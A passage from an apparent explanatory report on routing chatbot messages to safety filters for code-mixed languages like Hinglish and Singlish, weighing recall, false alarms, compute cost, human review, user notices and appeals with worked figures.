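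$$0.70 \times 0.90 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.75$$

$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.875$$

The second figure is a minimum because it leaves out messages that only the other filter catches. If the two filters' misses were independent, recall would be about 0.925. But the calculation assumes that the right filter does equally well on the messages the router now rescues, which are often short or oddly spelled. If it caught only 73% of them, the minimum would be about 0.83.

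The second filter adds false alarms too. If each filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them flags

$$1 - 0.98^2 = 0.0396$$

or about 4%. Requiring both filters to agree would cut false alarms to 0.04%, but it would also discard most of the benefit, because a wrong filter would have to confirm every correct flag.

A version that uses less compute runs the second filter only when the router is unsure. Suppose the router is unsure about 40% of messages. Suppose also that the right filter is its second choice for 25% of harmful messages, and that it is unsure about most of these, which make up 20% of all harmful messages.

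| Design | Minimum recall | False alarms | Filter runs per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice only | 0.75 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| Two filters when unsure | 0.85 | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| Two filters always | 0.875 | 4.0% | 2.0 |

In this example, the middle option achieves four-fifths of the gain with two-fifths of the extra computing. That advantage would shrink if the router often made errors with high confidence.

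The extra computing is minor for small filters. Khan and K S's text classifiers, with a few hundred million parameters each, took 1.2 to 3.1 milliseconds per message on one graphics card. Two filters can also run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slower one. A guard model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict needs far more computing, and doubling its workload could be expensive.

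The router should rank filters rather than languages. Suppose a Serbian message gets scores of 0.35 for Bosnian, 0.30 for Croatian, 0.20 for Serbian and 0.15 for English. The first three languages probably share a filter, so a router that picked the top two languages would gain nothing from its second choice. Adding the scores for each filter gives 0.85 for the shared filter and 0.15 for the English one, so the router can pick two different filters.

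The 95% in the worked example is too high for mixed-language text. When Radoła and colleagues had the detector GlotLID return its two best labels, both were right in only 20% of mixed sentences. But the second label doesn't have to be exactly right, because any second filter that can read romanised Hindi would work for the student's message. A team could therefore use a multilingual guard model as the second filter, whatever the detector's second label is.

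### Splitting a mixed message

If a language detector labels each word, the pipeline can split a message by language and send each part to its own filter. For the student's message, a Hindi filter would receive "ab jeene ka mann nahi karta", a plain statement of not wanting to live, without the friendly English small talk that would otherwise dilute it.

But some messages have a meaning that is clear only when both halves are read together. A schoolchild might receive the message "You told the teacher about me. Ab dekh kya hota hai", which ends with the Hindi for "now watch what happens". The English part alone is an ordinary complaint and the Hindi part alone could be about a cricket match, so only someone who reads both will recognise a threat.

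Splitting a message by language can also cause a filter to flag a joke. In "Kal exam hai, main toh mar gaya" ("There's an exam tomorrow, I'm dead"), the word *exam* makes it clear that nobody has died. If the splitter labels *exam* as English and removes it, the Hindi filter receives the Hindi for "tomorrow is, I have died". Splitting only between clauses and leaving single borrowed words in place would avoid that mistake.

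Because of these problems, a product should check each part of a message as well as the whole. The student's message would need four checks: the opening English clause, the Hindi clause, the closing request and the complete text. If each check independently flagged 2% of harmless text by mistake, about 8% of harmless messages with this structure would get at least one flag, compared with 2% of harmless messages in a single language. The real figure would probably be lower, because the checks cover some of the same words. Almost all the extra false flags would still affect people who mix languages.

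### Checking a sample whatever the label

The team can also make the random sampling used for testing a permanent safeguard by sending a small share of live messages to a multilingual guard model, regardless of what the router decided. This uses little computing and gives the team a steady supply of misrouted messages to study.

Sampling protects very few people directly. Suppose a product handles a million messages a day and misses 250 harmful Hinglish ones. A 1% sample would include two or three of those. If the guard model caught 60% of them, which is PolyGuard's rate on the hateful statements in romanised Hindi, it would find one or two a day. If it also wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless messages in the sample, reviewers would have to read about 200 false alarms a day. After a month, the team would have about 45 examples, enough to notice that most took the English route.

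The team could find more routing errors by sampling unevenly, for example by checking 20% of the messages with low language scores and 0.5% of the rest. It would then need to weight the results when estimating the overall failure rate, because low-scoring messages would be overrepresented. The small sample of high-scoring messages is still necessary, since those can be misrouted too.

None of this helps if the guard model has the same weakness as the live filters. Sabadin and colleagues warn platforms not to assume there was no harm when a system flags nothing in a language it hardly covers. Some of the sampled messages in those languages have to go to people who can read them.

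### Who pays when uncertainty means stricter treatment

Failing closed, which here means using a stricter path when the language detector is unsure, misses less harm but wrongly flags more harmless messages from people whose writing is hard to classify. Suppose that in both English and Hinglish, the normal path wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and the strict path 10%. If the detector is unsure about 5% of harmless English messages and 60% of harmless Hinglish ones, the system wrongly flags 2.4% of the English messages and 6.8% of the Hinglish ones.

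$$\text{English: } 0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 10\% = 2.4\%$$

$$\text{Hinglish: } 0.40 \times 2\% + 0.60 \times 10\% = 6.8\%$$

A Hinglish speaker would get false alarms nearly three times as often as an English speaker, even though each path treats both groups alike. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages a day would get about ten false alarms a week in Hinglish and three or four in English.

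Filters already misread dialect in this way. Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track" to express frustration (the MRT is Singapore's metro). Chua and colleagues report that human annotators recognised the idiom, but most of the filters flagged it as serious self-harm. They worry that people will switch to standard English in response. The filters would then appear to improve, because the hardest messages would no longer reach them.

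Much of this burden depends on what "stricter" means. Blocking a message because the detector is unsure penalises the writer for the detector's weakness. Running a second filter costs the company money but barely affects the writer unless it finds something. For possible self-harm, the safer path can be a more attentive reply. If the chatbot answered every uncertain message about tiredness by asking how the person was doing, the student would benefit, and someone who was merely tired would lose very little. With requests for dangerous instructions, though, a careful tone does not make a complete answer any less harmful.

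HaloGuard supports this kind of graded response because it returns a risk category and a confidence score with its verdict. A product can automatically block a clear case of computer crime and send a doubtful request for professional advice to a larger model or a person. This works only if the scores are reliable in each language. If the guard model misclassifies a Hinglish message with high confidence, the larger model will never receive it.

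Sabadin and colleagues recommend that platforms send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to human reviewers who speak them. This is probably the best way to handle a difficult dialect post, but also the most expensive. If a platform received a million posts a day and was unsure about 5% of them, reviewers would have to read 50,000 extra posts a day. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they handled 700 to 1,000 items a day. At that rate, the platform would need 50 to 72 reviewers on duty every day, all with the right languages. Human review is also too slow for live chat, where someone who has just written that they don't want to live needs an answer immediately, so any review has to happen alongside the chatbot's reply.

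### Telling users and letting them appeal

When a router changes which model answers, or sends a message down a stricter path, the product can tell the user. This is useful because users have information the router lacks, such as what language they wrote in and whether "I'm dead" was a joke. A notice such as "We treated this message as English" with a button to change the language would let a Hinglish speaker correct the label in seconds. The product could then give more weight to Hinglish in later messages without ruling out the person's other languages.

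Telling users is also fairer, because someone who gets a worse answer without explanation may rely on it when they should look elsewhere. Critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard made a similar argument before Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback.

A company may reasonably leave details such as the score or the trigger words out of its notices to avoid helping people who probe the filters. If notices appear too often, users stop reading them. A message saying "your conversation has been flagged" could also make a distressed person stop talking. For someone in distress, it seems better to offer support first and mention the change of model in plain, unalarming words.

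To appeal usefully, a user needs some idea of what went wrong. MrGuard writes a short explanation of each verdict, usually in the language of the prompt. If it explained in Hindi that the writer "says they have died", the student could see that it had taken the exam joke literally. Yang and colleagues found that without a reward for explaining in the user's language, MrGuard was slightly more accurate on two of three benchmarks but wrote its explanations mostly in English. They kept the reward. A second language model judged about 89% of the sentences in the Hindi explanations to be faithful to the prompt and the verdict, so roughly one sentence in nine could mislead the reader.

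The appeal also needs correct routing. If the same detector labels the appeal "English" and sends it to a reviewer who reads only English, the user will probably lose again for the same reason. Appeals about a misidentified language should therefore go to a reviewer chosen by the language the user states.

Appeals correct false alarms much more often than misses. Because the system flagged nothing, the student who gets a friendly chat about long days receives no notice, and is unlikely to complain that the chatbot's reply was too relaxed. A company that retrained its filters mainly on successful appeals would therefore make them flag less and less. To balance those examples, it would need to add harmful messages found by checking what the filters let through.
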